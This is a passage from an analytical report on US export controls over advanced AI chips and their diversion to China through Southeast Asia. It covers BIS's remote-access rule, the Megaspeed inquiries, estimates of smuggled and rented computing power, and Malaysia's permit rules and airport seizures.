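The rules became less clear in May 2025, when the Trump administration shelved the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said it would not enforce the rule's restrictions on AI models, which would have limited cloud services to China, according to the National Law Review. But its guidance that month told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Some exporters wondered whether BIS had suspended even the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers. BIS did not answer until May 31, 2026, when it said the requirement had applied all along, according to Crowell & Moring's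 *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Genuine data center operators could keep using the chips they had until further notice. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) gives the same account. Both firms describe guidance about the companies that receive chips, and neither mentions customers who only rent them.

### The dispute over the word "for"

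The 2023 rule covers chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS maintains that this control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips that such a company receives. BIS reads "for" to also cover shipments on a Chinese company's behalf. These include shipments in which the Chinese company is the real purchaser, directly or indirectly, and shipments to a data center where it is the only or main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power. BIS added that companies in violation should report themselves.

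| Arrangement outside China | Common reading before November 2026 | BIS's reading of the same law |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys the chips | License needed | License needed |
| A Malaysian-owned company buys them and rents most of its capacity to one Chinese customer | No license needed | License needed |
| A Malaysian-owned company buys them and rents a fifth of its capacity to a Chinese customer | No license needed | No license needed, judging by the 50% test |

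The 50% test can miss data centers that mostly serve Chinese companies. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 40% of the capacity, neither is the main user, although together they rent 80%. The new rule covers such cases by adding up the computing power that all Chinese customers rent and limiting the total to 12 million TPP.

BIS has a reasonable argument from the wording, since "for" is broader than "to". The 2009 opinion is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because it was about the service of renting computers, whereas the 2023 control applies to the shipment of the chip. BIS already treated the two separately in 2009. Exporters could then send some computers abroad without a license, provided that citizens of countries such as Iran and North Korea did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS told the company that this condition still applied if a cloud provider took over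 the computer, unless it was impossible to tell which machine a user was on. BIS also warned that different facts could lead to different obligations, and a hall of servers bought for one customer is very different from the shared pool of machines that the company had described.

BIS does not seem to have told anyone that it read the rules this way. An article in the National Law Review calls the new reading retroactive and says it may surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. Legal 500's article states outright that US controls did not bar data centers from providing this kind of access before November 2026. Other firms are more cautious. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that the old rules "arguably did not prevent" it, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the question "less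 settled" than the rules on direct sales.

WilmerHale also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict access to AI chips through cloud services. The bill has not become law. BIS's support suggests that it did not think it already had this power, although the bill would reach much further than data centers with one dominant Chinese customer. In its press release for the new rule, BIS (2026) says the rule brings protections on remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipments, which suggests that the two had differed.

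Companies that merely rented out spare capacity have a stronger case, and US courts are reluctant to punish people for breaking a rule whose meaning they could not have known. A company that bought chips with a Chinese client's money, for that client alone, has a weaker case because its purchase looks much more like one made "for" a Chinese company, however people understood the rule to apply to cloud services in general.

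### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed is the Singapore cloud company whose former head has links to the Shanghai data center with the Gigabyte rack. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore. In the year after June 2024, Megaspeed bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Most of what is known about its business comes from a New York Times report, which the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 summarized in *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*. The chips went to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia, from which Megaspeed could serve Chinese companies remotely. In Malaysia it operated through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix, which rents data center space.

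If 7Road was still Megaspeed's ultimate parent, sellers needed a license for each of these chips. Nvidia said it had checked and found that Megaspeed was headquartered in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders. Both accounts could be true if the Chinese owners had sold their shares, but a sale would not settle whether Megaspeed was buying for a Chinese company.

US officials also doubted that all the chips were in use. Megaspeed's office in Singapore was almost empty, the Taiwanese summary says, and when officials visited a Speedmatrix data center in September 2024, some of the chips were still in their boxes. The officials suspected that the chips might go on to China but had no firm evidence. Chips may be left in their boxes because they will be smuggled elsewhere or because a data center is still waiting for its power supply.

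Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024* describes a joint account of the Megaspeed inquiry that the US Commerce and Justice departments published in November 2026. The inquiry began in 2024, after officials noticed suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officers then inspected Megaspeed and questioned Alice Huang, whom the departments call its chief executive. Nvidia had therefore stopped selling to Megaspeed about four months before it said, in October 2025, that it had found no evidence of diversion. A seller can act on a suspicion that it can't prove, but customers and investors who heard only the denial would have had a more favorable view of the situation than Nvidia's sales staff did.

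The largest allegation comes from The Information, a technology news outlet, which reported that a network of companies in China and Singapore had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. It linked Megaspeed and Speedmatrix to the network. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Outlook India. At roughly $35,000 per chip, the price in the Lui case, Megaspeed's $2 billion in known purchases would cover fewer than 60,000 chips. If the 240,000 figure is right, either Megaspeed bought far more than the New York Times found, or other companies handled most of the chips.

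Outlook India says The Information described two activities, shipping hardware into China and renting out computing power from Southeast Asia. Both begin on paper with a Singapore company buying servers for Malaysia, so investigators have to look at the machines themselves to tell which activity is taking place.

Singapore's authorities have focused on what exporters declared. They said that servers had left Singapore for Malaysia and that they suspected the servers had been delivered elsewhere, contrary to the declarations, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). In February 2026 Singapore barred Huang from re-entering the country for giving investigators inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed. Her role is also unclear in the public record, because the company first listed her as managing director, she called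 herself chief executive, and the company later removed her position from its documents.

Malaysia announced its own inquiry on November 13, 2026. Its trade ministry said that Speedmatrix could import AI chips without a permit, but that re-exporting high-performance US chips had required one since July 2025. The ministry was working with customs to find out whether any of the chips had left the country. It said that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing, while Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that the ministry had never given Speedmatrix a re-export permit. These may be two versions of the same remark. If Speedmatrix had no permit, any re-export after the rule took effect broke Malaysian law. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed the month before the rule took effect, so chips could have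 left before a permit was required.

Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. His officials were still checking, so his statement is weak evidence of where the chips are. Neither the Malaysian nor the Singaporean inquiry had found that the chips reached China.

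On November 12 Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to count all its AI chips and independently assess its compliance. Its chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong, said that compliance and openness had always been priorities, and the company said it had cooperated with BIS inspections. It did not disclose how many chips it owns, which models they are, what BIS had examined or whether BIS had found violations. The count could refute all or most of the smuggling allegation if the law firm publishes the serial numbers and tests the machines. It would not show who had been renting the chips, and under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule the rentals could be a violation even if every chip is in Malaysia.

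Washington blacklisted Megaspeed in November without waiting for the count. BIS had released its remote-access rule on November 15, three days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly left his post. The attention on Nvidia may have hastened the release, and Morrison Foerster cites global concern about diversion and possible congressional hearings as background. BIS must have started drafting the rule before Huang left, because three days is too short to write 132 pages of regulation.

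### Why host countries wanted the business

Rented servers stay in the host country for years, while smuggled servers may pass through in days and earn money for only a few freight companies. Someone has to build and power the data center, and the owner collects rent throughout. Host governments could treat this as ordinary foreign investment, since it involved no lies to their customs officers and their own laws did not forbid it. It also brought in the advanced chips a country would need for its own AI industry, and local companies could work directly with Nvidia.

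Malaysia gained the most. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that the country had been adding about three gigawatts of data center capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of it to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, and said that some of the capacity built by American firms such as Oracle was probably for ByteDance too. Patel gave no breakdown, so his remarks are better evidence of large Chinese demand than of its exact share. Another guest, Jimmy Goodrich, described a site just across the border from Singapore where the Malaysian company YTL Power was building data centers. One was for a large Nvidia cluster, and the Chinese data center operator GDS ran the one next door.

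American cloud companies also rent to Chinese customers, and Patel named ByteDance as a top customer of both Oracle and Google, but they have many other customers. A small cloud company in Johor may have only one or two, and it may have ordered its servers, signed its lease and borrowed money because of a single Chinese contract. The New York Times has reported on A201, a Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced servers. Its computing power is meant for one large Chinese technology company. If that customer drops out, the owner will have to find another for the whole building, and few Malaysian companies need that much computing power.

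Part of this demand exists only because of US policy. The rental business did best when Washington restricted chip sales to Chinese companies but largely let them rent. Restrictions on renting, like those Washington imposed in November 2026, hurt the business. Allowing more direct sales could also hurt it, because a company that can install H200s in Shanghai has less reason to rent them in Johor. Malaysia and Thailand have little say over either decision.

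## How much passes through: the estimates and their limits

No government or company has published a count of the restricted chips that reach China through third countries. US exporters report each shipment to the government, which keeps the filings confidential for commercial and national security reasons, as Avellar and Grunewald note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Even the filings would be of limited help, because distributors pass many chips on to small resellers around the world, who can forge the papers for the next sale.

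Researchers estimate the flow of restricted chips from the traces it leaves, such as invoices, customs records, Chinese tenders, indictments and electricity use. Some totals count chips physically moved into China, and others count computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Many totals are in H100-equivalents, a unit in which one B200 counts as more than two H100s.

### Billing data

Nvidia used to break down its revenue by the customer's billing address. Singapore addresses accounted for $23.7 billion in the fiscal year to January 26, 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*. That was 18% of revenue and more than three times the previous year's figure. The share reached 22% in the quarter to July 2025, according to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*.

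Few of these goods went to Singapore. Nvidia said physical shipments there made up less than 2% of its revenue for the fiscal year, which was about $130 billion. At most $2.6 billion worth therefore arrived, and at least $21 billion worth of the goods billed to Singapore went somewhere else. A Singaporean minister, Tan See Leng, gave a lower figure of under 1%, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025).

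Nvidia's explanation is that customers have their invoices sent to one regional office. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Singapore's tax treaties attract such offices, according to IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia*. Nvidia also said that US-based customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data center chip revenue it billed to Singapore in the July 2025 quarter (Fortune, 2025). The Singapore total is therefore unlikely to consist mainly of sales to local front companies. But the 99% figure covers only Nvidia's direct customers, not whoever bought from them. Supermicro, for example, is a US-based Nvidia customer, and prosecutors allege that its servers went to China through a Bangkok company.

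The billing share can therefore overstate or understate how much passes through. It rises when an American company pays through Singapore for servers in Texas, although nothing has gone near China. The 27 servers in the Lui case do not affect it, because a Californian company bought them from a US manufacturer.

The accounts of Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary show a much larger figure, $104 billion of revenue in 2025, up 72% in a year. The figure is from the Financial Times, reprinted in CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. It counts sales by which Nvidia company records them, while the $23.7 billion counts them by the customer's address. The subsidiary's total also includes some revenue from Taiwan and China, so the difference between the two figures does not represent a fourfold increase.

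In late 2025 Nvidia began to break down its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately. Huang told the senators that the change helped shareholders understand where chips were being shipped. The new breakdown doesn't show that either, because a server that an American company installs in Johor now counts as American. He also denied that Singapore's share had ever been 22%, although Nvidia had reported that share when it sorted revenue by billing address. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, said that it is impossible to tell from public information whether the change had anything to do with export controls. Huang agreed to give the Senate Banking Committee a full account of chips sold or shipped to Southeast Asia. That account could be better than any public figure, but it would probably still not track chips beyond their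 first delivery.

Some analysts estimate how much of Nvidia's total revenue depends on Chinese demand. Nvidia reported $12.4 billion from China for the six months to July 26, 2026, or 7% of revenue. Culper Research puts Chinese demand at more than 20% of revenue for the previous fiscal year, according to Enikos' *Το μυστικό δίκτυο των μικροτσίπ*. Culper is a short seller, so it profits if Nvidia's share price falls. Its estimate covers Chinese demand by any route, including apparently lawful rentals, so even if it is right it does not measure smuggling.

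### Trade statistics

A shipment between two countries should appear in the customs records of both. If Taiwan recorded $3 billion of servers leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia recorded only $2 billion arriving, the $1 billion gap would need an explanation. Economists look for smuggling in many goods by comparing the two records.

Honest trade also produces gaps between export and import records. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually leave them out. Servers that leave Taiwan on December 30 may arrive in the next year's statistics, and goods that stay in a free-trade zone may never count as imports. Taiwan may also record Singapore as the destination of servers that then go by truck to Johor. Smuggling, however, may leave no gap. The 72 servers that Malaysian officers found at Kuala Lumpur's airport were labeled as computer parts. If the receiving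 side had accepted the same label, the two sets of records would have matched.

Trade data from only one of the two countries can still show a sudden change. Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to Taiwanese data in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*. That category includes AI chips but also processors unrelated to AI. These were also the last full months before the AI Diffusion Rule's May deadline, so every buyer had a reason to hurry, regardless of who its customers were.

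A pseudonymous newsletter, *The Data Center Empire in Malaysia*, estimates that Singapore and Malaysia imported $13 billion to $15 billion of Nvidia GPUs in the first four months of 2026. Its author tried to exclude unrelated goods from the data, but the figure still needs independent checking. The newsletter also says that most of the chips Singapore imports go on by land to Johor, Malaysia. If so, adding the two countries' imports could count some chips twice.

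Researchers also search records of individual shipments for the names of restricted chips. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s worth $642,060 that went to two Chinese companies through Vietnam and Malaysia. This is good evidence that the route exists but a poor measure of how much passes through it, because the search finds only shipments whose paperwork names the chip.

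### Chinese tenders and the C4ADS study

Chinese public bodies announce many of their purchases, and the notices sometimes name the chip. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined these notices with Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Its study, published on September 9, describes three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users.

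The first is direct purchase. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, about $30,000 each. Suppliers without proper credentials delivered the chips as part of contracts worth millions of dollars. Most buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

The second pathway runs through Southeast Asian traders. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight H100s. At about $35,000 per chip, the price in the Lui case, the 50 shipments would hold fewer than 400 chips.

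The third pathway is opaque ownership. The study's example is Megaspeed, whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, but does not present this figure as a measure of what went to China.

C4ADS believes its counts almost certainly understate the flow. It examined only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which want chips by the tens of thousands, do not have to publish tenders. A procurement notice may show what a university ordered without proving that it was delivered, and it seldom gives the route. The trade publication Capacity reported that Reuters found restricted servers in Chinese universities' procurement records but could not establish how the suppliers had obtained them.

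Tenders are more useful for identifying users than for measuring volume. In an earlier project with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers on the Entity List, the US list of foreign bodies that may not receive controlled goods without a license. A military laboratory may not need many more than fifty-six chips, which would be a trivial number for a technology company.

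### Court cases and the smuggling totals

The most cited early total comes from a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In it, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. They multiplied the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each sold in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers but had spoken to only some of them. Most of the fortyfold range comes from differences in sales between dealers, since one might sell a few dozen chips and another thousands.

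Two later estimates build on this one. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk projected the CNAS figure forward to 452,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates 660,000 for the same period, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

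Epoch AI blends two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI then discounts allegations that may be false or exaggerated and scales up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate follows the CNAS method, with some changes for 2025, and has a median of 700,000.

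Two cases make up 89% of the computing power in the first estimate's list of allegations. The servers in the Supermicro case account for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the missing Megaspeed chips for 111,000. Prosecutors have given a figure for only a few weeks of the Supermicro shipments to China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion order went to China, partly because the indictment says "most" of the servers did.

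The Megaspeed number is weaker. It comes from the difference between the 136,000 GPUs the company had imported by November 2025 and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, or they may have been in a warehouse. Epoch AI considers it possible that none were diverted.

Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records with a combined value of $13.3 billion. IBTimes UK explains that they include refundable deposits, overlapping commitments and deals that may not have been completed, so the total does not represent $13.3 billion of chips.

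The share of smuggling that is detected matters even more. Epoch AI puts it at 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, and supports the middle value with studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The true share could be higher, because smuggling leaves crates, customs forms and serial numbers, which tax evasion does not. It could also be lower, because Chinese law does not forbid the resale of these chips and buyers have no reason to come forward. The estimated total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%, and no public evidence shows where in that range the true share lies.

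The three estimates are not independent, so their similar totals are less reassuring than they look. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS assumptions about dealers, and some cases appear on both sides of Epoch AI's calculation. If dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters, all three totals are too high. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, and some of those chips may have been in the same Supermicro servers. Epoch AI avoids adding such figures together by keeping its two estimates separate until the end.

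Several allegations are also newer than Epoch AI's list, including the claim that a network linked to Megaspeed moved about 240,000 chips, more than the 157,000 in the whole list. According to Engadget, Bloomberg had found plans for dozens of data centers in western China that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors, and its sources say US officials now think China has smuggled at least that many. The US approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. If companies had delivered them all, they would probably have sold more chips to China legally in one year than had been smuggled there in all the years before.

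### Checking an order against the power supply

AI chips need a great deal of electricity, so a country can run only as many as its data centers can power. The $2.5 billion Supermicro order needs about 90 megawatts if each server draws 10 kilowatts. As an illustration, here is a second estimate, which starts from the chips' computing power:

1. At the price per server in the Lui case, the order buys about 8,870 servers, or 70,900 chips. Epoch AI, which assumes that half of the chips were B200s, arrives at about 80,000.
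2. An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so 70,900 of them have about 1.12 billion.
3. Clifford Kurz, an analyst at S&P Global Ratings, equates 12 million TPP with roughly one megawatt of contracted power, the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reported. The order would need about 94 megawatts.

If Thailand's "few hundred megawatts" of AI data centers means 300, the Bangkok buyer would have needed nearly a third of the national total. Separately, the newsletter on Malaysia matches $13 billion to $15 billion of GPUs with 0.5 to 0.7 gigawatts. At that ratio, this order would need roughly 95 to 115 megawatts, and US officials put it at about 100.

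The result is only illustrative because the inputs are rough. The buyer also ordered B200s, which cost more and draw more power. Applying Kurz's conversion to Epoch AI's figure of 141,000 H100-equivalents gives 186 megawatts, which is probably too high because B200s do more computing per watt. The calculation also does not show whether the servers were in China, in a third country or still in their boxes.

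The check also requires knowing how much capacity is running now, and governments often publish other figures. Malaysia's trade minister put the maximum demand of the country's 117 data centers at about 23,500 megawatts, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*. At Kurz's rate, this could power nearly 18 million H100s. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts all the AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so no realistic order would look suspicious against that capacity. But only 55 of the 117 data centers were operating in November, as The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants* reports, and many of them do ordinary cloud work.

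Estimating how many smuggled chips China could power is even harder. Published figures for its data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). The paper's own count is over 24 gigawatts, enough to power far more chips than China is thought to have.

### Rented computing power and the 24% figure

Since the November 2026 rule, news reports have often repeated that overseas data centers supply about 24% of China's AI computing power. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, for example, attributes the figure only to "research" and describes it as capacity that data centers in Malaysia and elsewhere have already provided.

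The Institute for Progress published the number in October 2026 as an estimate for the end of that year. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the institute expects 31% by the end of 2027, and that it warns this computing power is "difficult to measure" because cloud providers rarely name their customers and Chinese companies disclose very little.

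Accounts differ slightly on the figure. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* puts it at 22%, or about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million. The French bank Natixis cites the institute for 23%, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. Rounding could explain most of the difference. iG places three quarters of the rented power in Southeast Asia and Natixis about two-thirds, so the region would supply 15% to 18% of China's total. The rest of the rented power comes from elsewhere. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), for instance, describes a deal that gave Tencent the use of 15,000 chips in Japan.

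The institute's total of 4.6 million combines separate estimates for Chinese-made, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the supply and gets 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk analysis works backwards from what Chinese AI services would need and also gets about 2.8 million. Its writer warned that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out, and the result depends heavily on how busy the chips are assumed to be. Growth during 2026 may explain much of the gap between 2.8 million and 4.6 million.

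The rented part is even less certain. King puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is based on deals that journalists have confirmed. The upper one is King's estimate of everything available to rent worldwide, so it would be right only if Chinese customers had rented all of it. The institute's figure of 1 million is near the bottom of this range. If it is about right, Chinese companies now get more computing power from renting abroad than smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

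Natixis estimates that 32% of operating data center capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China through owners or tenants it could identify. The share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand and around 15% in Singapore. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the four-country share would be 63%. These shares are a better guide to how much business the countries could lose than to how many restricted chips Chinese companies use, because the capacity counted includes data centers without AI chips.

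| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Figure and range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's billing data | Revenue invoiced to Singapore addresses | Year to January 2025 | $23.7 billion (18% of revenue) | Under 2% of revenue came from goods shipped there |
| Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary | Revenue booked by Nvidia's own unit | 2025 | $104 billion | Includes some Taiwan and China revenue |
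| C4ADS, tenders | Restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research bodies | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips ($1.7 million) | Misses private buyers and unnamed chips |
| C4ADS, trade data | Shipments to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments ($13.4 million) | Misses falsely described goods |
| CNAS | Chips smuggled into China | 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | Sales per dealer are mostly guesswork |
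| ChinaTalk, smuggling | Chips smuggled into China | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Projects the CNAS figure forward |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled into China | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Share of smuggling detected is assumed |
| King | US-designed computing power rented by Chinese customers | Through 2025 | 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents | Upper figure assumes they rent everything available |
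| Institute for Progress | Computing power that Chinese companies use remotely abroad | End of 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents (22% to 24% of China's total) | Providers rarely name their customers |
| Natixis | China-linked share of data center capacity in four Southeast Asian countries | November 2026 | 32% (up to 63%) | Many tenants unknown; includes data centers without AI chips |

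## What the transit countries control under their own laws

The customs officers best placed to stop restricted chips work for the transit countries. A Malaysian officer's power to open or hold a crate comes from Malaysian law, so the officer has no legal ground to stop a shipment that breaks only a US rule.

The US claims authority over the chips wherever they go. American officials can prosecute people they manage to arrest, refuse licenses and blacklist companies, but they can't search a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur or Singapore unless the local government lets them. BIS's inspection of Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025 was voluntary, according to CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore*.

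Under its own laws, a transit country can add AI chips to its list of controlled goods, punish people who lie on customs forms or to suppliers, require data centers to report what they own, or let US inspectors in. Malaysia has taken a cautious step towards controlling the chips themselves, while Singapore has mostly prosecuted people for lying to get them.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 controls the export, transit, transshipment and brokering of goods that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The trade ministry (MITI) keeps a list of these goods, and exporting them requires a permit. In June 2025, while looking into a report that engineers had used Malaysian data centers to build AI models for China, the ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune (2025).

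In March, the ministry had explained why it was reluctant to list the chips. According to The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025), exporters would need a permit to send listed chips anywhere, even to the United States, and American manufacturers in Malaysia would also have to comply. The ministry would first have to work out which chips could help to build such weapons. Malaysia tests and packages many of the world's chips, so a badly drafted listing could have delayed much ordinary trade.

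Malaysia took a halfway measure on July 14, 2025. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) announced that "all" such shipments now needed a permit. Its legal basis, section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, is a catch-all for goods that are not on the control list, and is much narrower than the announcement. The section requires exporters to notify the ministry 30 days ahead if they know or have reason to suspect that the goods will serve a "restricted activity", which the act defines as work on weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, or dealings with people who do such work. The ministry then decides whether to allow the shipment and require a permit.

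The law firm Rahmat Lim concluded in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use does not have to notify anyone. Baker McKenzie reached the same conclusion in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*.

A trader in Kuala Lumpur who wants to send H200 servers to a shopping website in Hangzhou needs a license under US law and will probably not get one. Malaysian law apparently doesn't require the trader to report the shipment if the trader honestly believes that the servers will only be used for product recommendations. If the buyer were a missile laboratory, the trader would have to notify the ministry. Deliberately failing to do so could mean up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million ringgit (about $2.5 million), or twice that fine for a company.

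The Malaysian rule's definitions of the chips largely copy the US ones, according to Baker McKenzie, and a permit application must include a re-export license from the country the chips came from. US officials normally refuse to license re-exports to China, so this requirement would usually block an honest applicant who wanted to send chips there, but it doesn't stop smugglers, who don't apply for permits.

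### The gap in the law

The Rakyat Post reported on November 30, 2026 that the government had admitted it "lacks specific laws" to stop companies from physically re-exporting chips, but the ministry had said two weeks earlier that the chips needed a permit to leave the country.

The claim that laws are missing is the news site's wording, and ministers' own statements were narrower. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani came closest to saying it on November 12, when reporters asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If the company bought GPUs for its own data centers, he said, "then I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He was talking about using chips in Malaysia, which the act does not restrict. The same day he said that some companies had rented data center space, imported GPUs and re-exported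 them without ever using them in Malaysia. *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* reports that the government was still examining whether existing laws could deal with this.

Malaysia has a rule on re-exporting AI chips, and breaking it is a crime. But as two law firms read it, the rule applies only when a link to weapons of mass destruction is suspected, and it does not forbid a sale to a Chinese company merely because the United States does. The trade ministry described the 2025 rule as a way to close gaps while it considered adding the chips to its control list. In a July 2026 notice to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, it still called them "unlisted" goods.

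The ministry could try to stretch the rule, since "restricted activity" includes dealing with people involved in weapons work, and some Chinese buyers have military ties. But prosecutors would have to show that the exporter knew of such involvement or had reason to suspect it, which is hard when several resellers stand between the exporter and the user. Listing the chips would remove that problem because the exporter would need a permit regardless of what it knew.

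### The seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

Customs officers have nevertheless used the act to seize servers. On June 5, 2026, they inspected a warehouse in the airport's free-trade zone and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million). The paperwork listed them as "computer components". Officers believe the servers were bound for another Asian country and opened an investigation under section 12, according to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026).

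At the same press conference, the airport's customs director described an attempt to smuggle 4,760 vape cartridges, believed to contain methamphetamine, inside computer casings. The sender had declared them as computer spare parts, a label also used to hide servers.

On October 15 officers found another 30 servers in the free-trade zone, worth 49.5 million ringgit (about $12 million). They were being shipped from one Asian country to another with papers describing them as electronic components, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Each was worth about $400,000, compared with $180,000 in June, so they probably held newer chips or more of them. The Associated Press (2026) reported that customs said the shipment lacked the required permit, but neither report names the section of the act.

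In June the customs director had said that exporters must notify the authorities when they know of or suspect a restricted activity. In October his successor spoke as if the permit were needed regardless. A defense lawyer would probably use that difference. The false labels help the authorities' case, since an exporter with a lawful shipment has little reason to disguise it, but they do not prove that anyone suspected weapons work. An exporter could be evading American rules or taxes and know nothing about the final user.

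Customs links both seizures to one syndicate and says they are among at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The two it has described add up to 102 million, so the others were either small or not included in the rounded total. In both cases officers called in the local company that had handled the freight, but they did not name the owner of the servers, the destination country or the maker of the chips.

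The two seizures total about $25 million, while prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that $510 million of servers reached China in a few weeks. The seizures show that Malaysian officers do stop servers in transit, but they are poor evidence of how often servers get through.

### Singapore and the Aperia case

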